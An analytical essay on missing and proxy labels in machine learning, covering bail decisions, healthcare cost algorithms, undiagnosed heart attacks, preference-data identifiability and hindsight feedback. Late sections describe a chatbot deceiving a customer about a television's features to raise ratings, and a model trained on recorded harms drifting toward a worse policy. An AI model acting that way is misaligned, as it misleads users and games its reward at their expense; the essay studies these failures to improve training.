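After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could decide better in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used more than half a million cases from 2008 to 2013 to train and test a model that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Courts can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released, so the data has no label for defendants who were kept in jail.

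De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe what a model learns from such data. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of misconduct Y given the file X. The released cases give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means the judge released the defendant. The two are equal if judges decide from the file alone, but judges also see the defendant. Suppose they release people with three earlier arrests only when a relative comes to vouch for them, and the files don't mention relatives. The model will learn that people with three earlier arrests are fairly safe to release, which may be true only of those with a relative in court.

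Kleinberg and colleagues could compare the algorithm with judges because cases reach the judges in a court more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 70, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm jail the 20 it considers riskiest. They then compare missed court dates among the remaining 70 with those among the strict judge's 70. They know the outcomes for all 90, so they don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The method, called contraction, cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released any of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

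The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. In a wider simulation, it reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The simulation involves some guesswork because the researchers had to infer the outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files.

New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, but they might also have wanted to prevent violent crime or avoid worsening racial inequality. Either aim would be an *omitted payoff*, something decision-makers care about that is absent from the outcome the model predicts. When an algorithm prevents more missed court dates than judges did, the comparison may therefore cover only one of the judges' aims.

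Kleinberg and colleagues therefore calculated how the algorithm's choices would affect these other aims. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime. Failures to appear still fell by 24.6% when the algorithm had to match the racial make-up of the judges' jail population, and by 23.0% when it had to release all racial groups at equal rates. This is good evidence that neither aim accounts for the judges' poorer results. But the researchers could run these tests only because court files record arrests and race. If a judge releases a risky defendant who is the sole carer of two children, and the file doesn't mention the children, an analyst will count the release as a mistake.

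In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use the assignment of judges to correct how a model is trained. They imagine a judge so lenient that she releases nearly everyone. Because her cases are a random sample, the misconduct rate among the people she releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they estimate her results by extrapolating from the most lenient real judges. Their algorithm, which also removes racial disparities between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional model's. The method assumes that the extrapolation holds, which is a fairly mild assumption where some judges release almost everybody.

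Common statistical corrections for missing outcomes give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. This doesn't work for defendants whom no judge would release, because no similar defendants were released. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the experts' decision as the true label wherever the experts, in this case judges, nearly always agree.

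They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The outcome was whether the child was removed from home, which was known only for reports that call workers had passed on for investigation. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance. In a partly simulated version, a model trained only on known outcomes did badly, but this showed only when the test data included cases that workers had confidently screened out. The extra labels may also reflect harms other than removal, since call workers consider more kinds of risk to the child.

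The method depends on experts being right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave cases where experts agree because of a shared misconception to later work. American war planners agreed about fire for decades, and a dataset completed with their judgements would have recorded fire's contribution to the damage as zero.

### Health costs in place of health

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its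 programme if this score was above the 97th percentile.

Judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict, the algorithm treated Black and white patients about equally. Among patients with the median score, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

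The two findings are compatible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore had to underrate the needs of Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

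They then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
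| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled depending on the model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered, because each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to replace the label with one that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

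Predicting costs was defensible, since the programme exists partly to save money. Illness is a better label, but the programme is meant to help patients, and health systems only assume that the sickest will benefit most. Neither label measures how much a particular patient would gain from an extra nurse.

More recent work has found that adding inputs can make a model trained on a substituted outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), by Julian Nyarko of Stanford and two colleagues, challenges the common view that extra data can only help. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) reports that they trained one model of medical risk with 150 predictors and another with 128. The smaller model repeatedly identified more high-need patients, and it enrolled more Black patients.

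Suppose a model is trained to predict cost in place of need, and cost equals need plus access to care. An input related only to access, such as the distance to the nearest specialist, improves the prediction of cost. It also lowers the scores of patients who live far away, however ill they are. If the model were trained on need itself, with enough data it would learn to ignore that input. Collecting more inputs is the usual way to fix a missing input, but when the outcome has been substituted, it can improve the prediction of the substitute instead of the outcome that matters.

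### Heart attacks that nobody diagnosed

Obermeyer and colleagues measured health partly by counting diagnoses, and a diagnosis exists only if a doctor made one. A heart attack, for example, can go unrecognised and still leave a scar that an MRI scan can show years later.

Barbier, Themudo and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term prognosis of unrecognized myocardial infarction detected with cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, studied heart scans of 248 randomly chosen 70-year-olds and grouped those with scars by whether a hospital had ever diagnosed a heart attack. *Unrecognized myocardial infarctions assessed by cardiovascular magnetic resonance* reports Barbier's figures as 4.4% with a recognised heart attack and 19.8% with an unrecognised one. A dataset built from hospital diagnoses would therefore record a heart attack for fewer than one in five of the people with scars and label the rest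 as never having had one.

Doctors often call these heart attacks silent, but *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* warns that the term can mislead. Many patients remember symptoms when asked. Some had not thought the symptoms serious enough to see a doctor, and others saw a doctor who missed the diagnosis. Most of the heart attacks that systematic scanning uncovers are small, so the missing cases are probably milder on average than the recorded ones. But earlier studies, which detected unrecognised heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs), found similar death rates after recognised and unrecognised ones.

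The effect on a trained model depends on how the missing cases are distributed. Let p(x) be the probability that a patient with file x has had a heart attack, and c(x) the probability that such a heart attack enters the record. The model learns the product,

P(recorded | x) = c(x) × p(x).

If doctors are equally likely to miss a heart attack in any patient, a model trained on their records gives probabilities that are too low but still ranks patients correctly. If that likelihood varies between patients, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 10% of group A and 5% of group B have had a heart attack, and doctors recorded 20% of the cases in group A and 60% of those in group B. The recorded rates are 2% for A and 3% for B, so the model rates group B as higher risk even though its true rate is half that of group A.

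*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how such differences arise when doctors test some groups less and untested patients are labelled healthy in the data. Jeong and colleagues have since measured how widely c can vary. They took participants with blood values in the diabetes range and ranked them by how likely they were to have a diagnosis, based on the rest of their files. Diabetes was on record for 20% of the lowest tenth and 98% of the highest tenth.

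The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. Jeong and colleagues found that doctors recognised anaemia more often in poorer and non-white patients, the opposite of what one might expect from the study of health costs. Over five years, recognition was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived fifth, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Severity did not explain the differences. A developer who applied the cost study's correction to these labels would have made them worse.

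### Two hospitals with the same records

Many pairs of values for c(x) and p(x) give the same product. A recorded rate of 3% could mean that 5% of patients have the disease and doctors record 60% of cases, or that 10% have it and doctors record 30%. The invented hospital faces the same difficulty when it chooses a discharge policy. The table below shows harms per 1,000 patients. World A is the hospital as first described, and world B differs only in the unrecorded harms of early discharge.

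| Policy | Recorded harms in both worlds | Unrecorded in world A | Total in world A | Unrecorded in world B | Total in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discharge | 80 | 40 | 120 | 10 | 90 |
| Late discharge | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 110 |

Late discharge is better in world A, and early discharge is better in world B. The hospital's records are identical in both.

Any procedure that uses only those records, whether a simple average or the largest neural network, makes the same recommendation in both worlds because the records are the same. Early discharge is the wrong recommendation in world A and late discharge is the wrong one in world B, so no such procedure can be right in both.

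Choosing at random does not help. A procedure that recommends early discharge with probability p is wrong with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in one of the worlds the procedure is wrong at least half the time. Statisticians say the better policy is not *identifiable* from the record, meaning that nobody can determine it from those data without further assumptions.

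The records are still useful despite the proof. An analyst can conclude from them that late discharge can be the better policy only if early discharge causes at least 20 more unrecorded harms per 1,000. The records can't establish that A and B are the only possibilities, but an analyst who knew this from another source might also prefer early discharge, because wrongly choosing it would cause 10 extra harms in world A, while wrongly choosing late discharge would cause 20 in world B.

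A published dispute over chest X-rays involved the same problem. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had reported that models underdiagnosed disease in under-served groups of patients. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) replies that they could not use their data to separate bias in the models from bias in the dataset, whose labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. The paper suggests that researchers may need to add assumptions about how the data came about, and it does not defend the models as fair.

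### Ways to tell the worlds apart

The hospital could look in its existing data for possible signs of the unrecorded deaths at home, such as repeat prescriptions that nobody collects. But the analyst has to know how closely uncollected prescriptions follow deaths at home, and the hospital can't learn this from records that don't include the deaths.

Wang, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enhanced Handheld ECGs to Screen for Prior Myocardial Infarction in Rural India*, collected the data needed to link ECG traces to heart damage. At health centres in Tamil Nadu, they recorded the heartbeats of 5,301 people with a $60 handheld device. Every participant was also due an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that can reveal damage consistent with an old heart attack. The researchers trained a model to predict the scan result from the ECG.

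About 1.5% of participants had such damage, but the rate was 9.3% among the 2.5% whom the model rated riskiest. The labels did not depend on a doctor suspecting a heart attack, although people who never visit a health centre were still missing from the data.

Another institution may already have recorded the effect. According to Scientific American, Obermeyer's group matched more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs with national death certificates to predict cardiac arrest. The group used an ordinary network, and Obermeyer told the magazine, "What is interesting is the data it's learned from."

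Without a trace or another source, the analyst needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. Suppose the analyst at the invented hospital assumes that unrecorded harms are always a fixed proportion of recorded ones. The analyst would then conclude that early discharge is better, because it has fewer recorded harms. In world A, both the assumption and the conclusion are false. Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation is easier to defend because it starts from a known fact about how courts assign cases. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) represents disease as a hidden state and models unequal testing and diagnosis separately. Its corrections depend on that model of testing and diagnosis being right.

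Schubert and colleagues show how such a correction can fail. In their simulation of selective testing, they gave more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. The model still ranked untested patients in the wrong order when they calculated the weights from its own inputs. The ranking became useful again when they used the true probability of testing, which also depended on a clinical sign hidden from the model, but developers working with real patients don't know that probability.

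### Whether general knowledge fills the gap

Large language models are trained on medical textbooks and journals as well as hospital records, so their answers can include the fact that patients sent home too early sometimes die there. Such a model might therefore allow for home deaths even when the hospital's data omit them.

The two-worlds proof covers only procedures that use nothing but the record, so it does not rule out help from general knowledge. A developer could ask a language model what a readmission dataset leaves out, then collect it. A model could also use published research to judge whether world A is more plausible than world B. But knowing that early discharge sometimes kills people is not enough to tell whether it causes 10 or 40 unrecorded harms per 1,000 at this hospital. To learn the rate, someone has to count the harms or find evidence from similar hospitals.

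Even a model that had learned the right figure might not use it after further training. Suppose the hospital is in world A and trains a language model to recommend discharge policies, rewarding it for fewer recorded harms. Recommending late discharge because of the home deaths leads to 100 recorded harms, while recommending early discharge leads to 80 and so receives a higher reward. Training therefore makes the model more likely to recommend early discharge, although this causes 10 more harms in total. The model may still describe home deaths correctly when asked, but using that information to recommend a policy lowers its reward here.

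Where the recorded and unrecorded harms favour the same policy, training does not discourage the model from using the knowledge, so it may continue to do so. Experiments are needed to show how much of the knowledge survives in other situations. The nearest evidence comes from models of ECGs, which have no medical text to draw on. Schubert and colleagues took three foundation models, which other researchers had already trained on large collections of ECGs for general use, and trained them further on tested patients. The models still did worse than chance on untested patients.

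The Tamil Nadu model was also first trained on other data, Swedish ECGs labelled by whether the patient had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, which misses unrecognised heart attacks. Wang and colleagues then trained it further on about 2,100 Indian participants, using the scan results as the label. On the other participants it reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for a standard American risk score. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but their results are what one would expect if the label used in the last stage of training matters more than the general knowledge a model has gained before it.

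## Which differences a set of paired answers can register

Preference data has no list of fields to inspect, so its gaps are harder to spot than those in the hospital's record. Each label compares two answers, so it can only carry information about how they differ. If neither answer in any pair mentions a danger, raters cannot show that they would want to hear about it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

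Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model of such choices in 1952. Others soon added features to it. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall in 1973 treated each competitor's ability as a weighted sum of its characteristics. For paired answers, let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences between answer A and answer B in features such as length, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights that raters give those features. Then

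P(rater prefers A) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the weighted differences add up to zero and approaches 100% as the total grows in A's favour. To fit the model, a developer searches for the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. The probability of those choices, viewed as a function of the weights, is the *likelihood*.

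### A feature that never differs within a pair

If feature 2 is the same in both answers of every pair, then d₂ = 0 throughout. That makes w₂d₂ zero whatever w₂ is, so no predicted probability depends on w₂. The likelihood is the product of those probabilities, so it doesn't depend on w₂ either.

In an invented example, a hospital trains a chatbot to advise patients who are going home. Feature 1 is whether the answer uses a bulleted list, and feature 2 is whether it warns the patient which symptoms need urgent help. The hospital collects 100 pairs. In each pair one answer has a list and the other doesn't, and no answer has a warning. Raters choose the list 75 times. The best fit has σ(w₁) = 0.75, which gives w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

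75 ln 0.75 + 25 ln 0.25 ≈ −56.2,

and it stays at −56.2 whether w₂ is 0, 2.20 or −50. With 10,000 pairs of the same kind, the hospital would know w₁ much more precisely and still know nothing about w₂. The same would be true if every answer had included the warning.

The missing weight matters when the model scores an answer unlike those in the data. Suppose raters must choose between a list without a warning and a plain paragraph with one. If w₂ = 0, the model predicts that they will choose the list 75% of the time. If w₂ = 2.20, it predicts 25%. Both values fit the 100 labels equally well, so no procedure can choose between them from those labels alone, just as none could tell the hospital's two worlds apart.

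Real datasets are rarely so clear-cut. If the warning differs in one pair out of 200, a set of 10,000 labels contains only 50 comparisons that bear directly on it. A developer who judges by the size of the dataset will overestimate how much a model can learn about the warning.

Some flat directions, meaning changes to the scores that leave the likelihood unchanged, are harmless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change the likelihood, because the constant cancels in every comparison. It also leaves the ranking of those answers unchanged. The score given to the warning can change the ranking, because the chatbot can include the warning in one answer and leave it out of another.

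### Features that always differ together

Now suppose that feature 2 does vary, but always in a fixed proportion to feature 1, so that d₂ = c × d₁ in every pair. Then

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = (w₁ + c × w₂) × d₁,

and the labels can reveal only the sum w₁ + c × w₂. Suppose every answer with a warning is also 200 words longer than its rival, and raters choose it in 75 pairs out of 100. If the weight on length is per hundred words, the data require that w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.10. The table shows some of the weights that satisfy this, and what each set predicts for a new pair in which the answers are equally long and only one has the warning.

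| Weight on the warning | Weight per 100 words | Predicted choice of the warning, training pairs | Predicted choice of the warning, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 3.10 | −1.00 | 75% | 96% |

When raters prefer a longer answer with warnings to a shorter one without them, their choice alone doesn't show whether they value warnings, like long answers, or value warnings enough to tolerate the length. The surveyors at Hiroshima had the same difficulty separating blast damage from fire damage.

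Both examples follow from one rule about a table of the differences, with a row for each pair and a column for each feature. The labels can determine every weight only if no column is all zeros and none is a weighted sum of the others. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states a condition of this kind for a model that also gives each competitor its own strength. For language models, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) conclude in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that if the answers to a prompt are near-duplicates, a developer can't learn some things about the raters' preferences from them, however many comparisons the raters make.

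### What fills in a weight the labels leave open

Every trained model gives some score to an answer with a warning, so when the labels don't determine how the warning affects that score, something else must. In a linear model it is usually *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that developers add to keep the model from fitting noise. The common ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the hospital's first dataset, any nonzero weight on the warning would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so the fitted weight is exactly zero. Someone reading the fitted model could easily mistake that zero for evidence that raters don't care about warnings.

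When the warning and the length vary together, a ridge penalty divides the weight between them in a way that depends on the units of length. If length is measured in hundreds of words, a very light penalty gives weights of about 0.22 for the warning and 0.44 for length, and the model predicts that raters will choose the warning 55% of the time when lengths are equal. If length is measured in units of 200 words, the same choices by the same raters lead to a prediction of 63%.

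A neural reward model has no separate weight for each feature. Developers start with a language model already trained on a great deal of text, then adjust it to fit the labels. Where the labels contain little information about a difference between answers, the scores depend on what the starting model had learned and on how training on other differences carries over.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two starting points, Llama and Gemma, with the same data and settings. They then had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in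 training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with another dataset, the two came close together only after roughly 100,000 pairs, and models built on a third starting point, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, so the labels must have contained some information about these values, and the likelihood was not perfectly flat. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that the starting model has a lasting influence where the labels provide little information.

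Changing only the random seed can change which answers a reward model prefers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five language models that differed only in their seeds. On held-out chat preferences, the largest reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different starting points each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports similar disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data, and shows that not all of it can be explained by constants added to the scores, which don't affect which answer a model prefers.

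### Reading a dataset before training on it

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out which differences a preference dataset contains. They published a first version in October 2025. Their starting point is that three things go into each example, which they write as

Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p).

Someone writes a prompt p, language models usually produce the answers r_A and r_B, and a rater supplies the label y. The prompts and answers alone determine the dataset's *measurable preferences*, the features that differ within pairs and for which raters could therefore show a preference. A developer can study these before paying for any labels. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which answer the raters chose.

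The researchers look for differences without deciding in advance what they might be. They convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few active features. They allow 32 features per dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.

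At this stage a feature is only a number. A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "refuses user's request". Another language model then labels 300 other pairs using that description, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features per dataset pass.

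To find the expressed preferences, they fit a logistic regression for each feature,

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where y = 1 means that the rater chose answer A, z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. Raters often favour longer answers, and including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in them. This works only if length and the feature sometimes vary separately. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

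They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, where visitors to a public website choose between chatbots; Community Alignment; PRISM; HH-RLHF; PKU-SafeRLHF; the Tulu 3 mixture; and a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

On the five datasets the researchers examined most closely, the features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. (AUC is the same as AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.) On LMArena the features did almost as well as the reward model, at 0.700 against 0.716. On HH-RLHF they scored only 0.587 against 0.789, so the short list of features misses much of what guided those raters. Many Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, which gave the researchers another check. About 60%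 of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of answers being explained, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Raters with identical opinions would have left quite different records in PRISM and Community Alignment, because the two projects generated their answers differently. Both told people to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 language models, and those answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write several answers at once that represented "diverse values", and those differ in substance, for example in whether they recommend luxury or a tight budget.

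On LMArena, the strongest preference voters expressed was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that voters had often chosen a model that complied with a toxic request over one that correctly refused it. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models on the revised data. On the safety part of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. Scores on the rest of the test did not change significantly.

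That repair was possible because the data contained the bad votes. If no model on LMArena had ever refused, the dataset would have contained no votes on refusals to reverse.

### Voting against an effect and having no vote on it

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower than their rivals at equal length. This feature differed in 13% of pairs, and raters saw it and tended to vote against it. A developer who found that a reward model trained on these data marked down environmental advice would therefore be wrong to conclude that the data had left the environment out.

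The raters' reasons seem to have had little to do with the environment. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues conclude that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. But the size of the penalty varied with raters' politics and country, so attitudes probably played some part. The request for "diverse values" may have pushed sustainability into answers where it didn't belong.

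The labels therefore support only the conclusion that people dislike unrequested environmental advice. A reward model may also penalize environmental advice on prompts where it is relevant. Relevant advice is in effect a separate feature, and if few pairs in the dataset contrast an answer that includes it with one that doesn't, the labels will do little to prevent this.

Raters cannot register an effect if the answers they compare do not differ in it. Suppose a developer collects pairs of answers to travel questions, and both answers always recommend flying. Raters may care about emissions, but their choices cannot show it. To learn what they want, the developer needs some answers that recommend the train. The sustainability data, by contrast, already have plenty of variation but need prompts for which green advice would be useful.

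Raters can also overlook a difference that is there in the text. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention the rater pays to it, and η is a habit such as favouring a familiar format. (These symbols are separate from those in the regression above.) With β near zero and no such habit, choices split about evenly, exactly as they would between two equally good answers.

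The fitted weight on the overlooked feature is near zero, and additional labels make the developer more confident in that estimate, which is arguably worse than a flat likelihood. If raters attend slightly to the feature, the developer can in principle learn which answer is better from enough labels. The number required grows as 1/β², where β measures attention, so halving attention quadruples it. Xing also proves that separating value, attention and habit requires assumptions beyond the choice data.

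### Creating pairs that differ

A developer who wants labels on a suspected effect must first name it. For the discharge chatbot, nurses and former patients could list what the advice should mention and what harm bad advice could do.

The next step is to check whether the answers in the existing pairs differ on each item. A sparse autoencoder may reveal differences that nobody had listed. For an effect that already has a name, a more direct method is to have a language model read a sample of pairs and mark which answer has more of it. Movva and colleagues did this with 10,000 pairs per dataset to compare preferences across datasets. If nearly every mark is "neither", more labels on the same pairs will not help. The marks also show whether the effect always comes with something else, such as extra length.

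*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes a way to discover differences between items without embeddings. A language model compares items two at a time and describes in free text how they differ. The researchers group these descriptions into features, estimate how much of each feature every item has, and discard features that they cannot estimate reliably from the comparisons. In a test on 200 invented cover letters, the method recovered all the qualities that the researchers had planted, while models given the whole set at once missed some.

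If the pairs don't vary, the developer has to create some that do. The best evidence that this works comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the study that produced Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about which values a chatbot's answers should reflect. In English, the 21 language models they tested nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked for four answers with diverse values in a single request, the figure was 60%.

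They then tested whether this variation affects what a model can learn. Using PRISM's prompts, they created one dataset with PRISM's own answers from 21 models, one with independent answers from a single model, and one with deliberately diverse answers from that same model. An automated judge labelled all three by the same rule, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. Models fine-tuned on either set of independent answers beat the original model at following the rule only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on the diverse answers beat it about 70–90% of the time. Only the answers differed between the datasets, so the gap can be attributed to them. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from the pairs, not what people want. It also shows that using more models doesn't guarantee more varied answers.

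A request for diverse values is imprecise, as the sustainability advice suggests. A developer interested in a particular effect can have a language model rewrite an answer to change only that. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses this technique and acknowledges that the rewrites are only approximate. A model asked to add a warning will probably also make the answer longer, so the two answers would again differ in more than one feature. The hospital would need some pairs in which the warning replaces other text of the same length, and others in which only the length changes.

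To reduce labeling costs, Han and colleagues generate many answers per prompt, calculate which pairs would be most informative, and send only those to raters. In their experiments with language models, this gave better results than arbitrary pairs for the same number of labels. But their method can only choose among answers that some model has written, and it estimates how informative a pair is from the model's representation of the text, so it can't be relied on to pick out a difference that this representation lacks.

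Once the pairs exist, a modest number of labels may be enough to estimate w₂. Suppose the hospital creates 100 pairs that are identical except for the warning, and raters choose the version with the warning 90 times. Then w₂ = ln 9, or about 2.20. No number of the original labels could have distinguished this value from zero.

### Differences that escape the procedure

An automated list of differences is never complete. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. For example, two dosage instructions that differ by one digit could have almost the same embedding. The length of the list also depends on the number of features. In Community Alignment, the method found 24 distinct, describable differences with 32 features and 72 with 128, so an effect missing from the shorter list may still vary in the data.

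The regressions also show correlation, not causation. An answer that mentions sustainability may lose because it fails to address the question, and controlling for length doesn't separate the effect of that failure from the effect of mentioning sustainability. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause raters' choices. Pairs of answers rewritten to differ in one respect give much better evidence of causation, provided the rewriting changed nothing else.

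Rewriting the answers cannot add information about a consequence that appears only after the rating. The hospital could create thousands of pairs in which one answer advises going home today and the other advises staying until Friday. The fitted weight on discharge date would then reflect what raters believe about leaving early. If the raters don't know how many patients die at home, the labels will not contain that information.

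## What raters cannot see when they judge an answer

Suppose a rater compares two answers from the discharge chatbot, one advising a patient to go home today and the other to stay until Friday. The rater does not know how the patient will be next week, and may not know what the chatbot found if it looked something up before answering. If the patient's daughter has to take a week off work to look after him, nobody asks her to rate the answers. The rater's label still carries information, unlike a label on a feature that never differs within pairs, but it only shows how the answers looked to one person at one moment.

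### Ratings given before the result

When the result comes after the rating, the label records the rater's forecast rather than the result. Random errors in these forecasts do limited harm because they tend to average out over many raters. But an answer can also change the forecast used to rate it. A patient who reads a confident promise of a quick recovery will expect one, and will rate the answer based on that expectation.

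Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this with two quantities. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop really have which features. Let z be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, and θ what the user wants. EU(s, z; θ) is the benefit the user can expect from then on if s is the true state. In slightly simplified notation,

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z; θ),

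hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) × EU(s, z; θ).

Here b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability a separate model of the world assigns to it. Both formulas include the user's state of mind because it affects what the user does next, such as which television to buy. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing b, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. It can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a choice that turns out better according to w.

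*Hindsight feedback* is a rating that someone gives after seeing what followed from the answer. Liang and colleagues prove that it approaches an ideal rating as the rater sees further ahead. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and each step counts for γ times the one before, then whatever happens after the first N steps can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

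With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. It covers only what happens after the rater stops watching, and it assumes the rater sees everything that matters before then.

### A chatbot that sells televisions

Exposing real people to bad advice and waiting for the harm would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. They built three tasks in which a chatbot helps someone choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each task has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for the product task. For each conversation they made up three options, each with a price and eight features. Each feature can be listed as present, listed as absent or left unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations per category. The chatbot sees the whole table of features, but the customer sees at most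 the prices and has to ask about the rest.

Each customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. The researchers scored the outcome by a fixed rule and called the score true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

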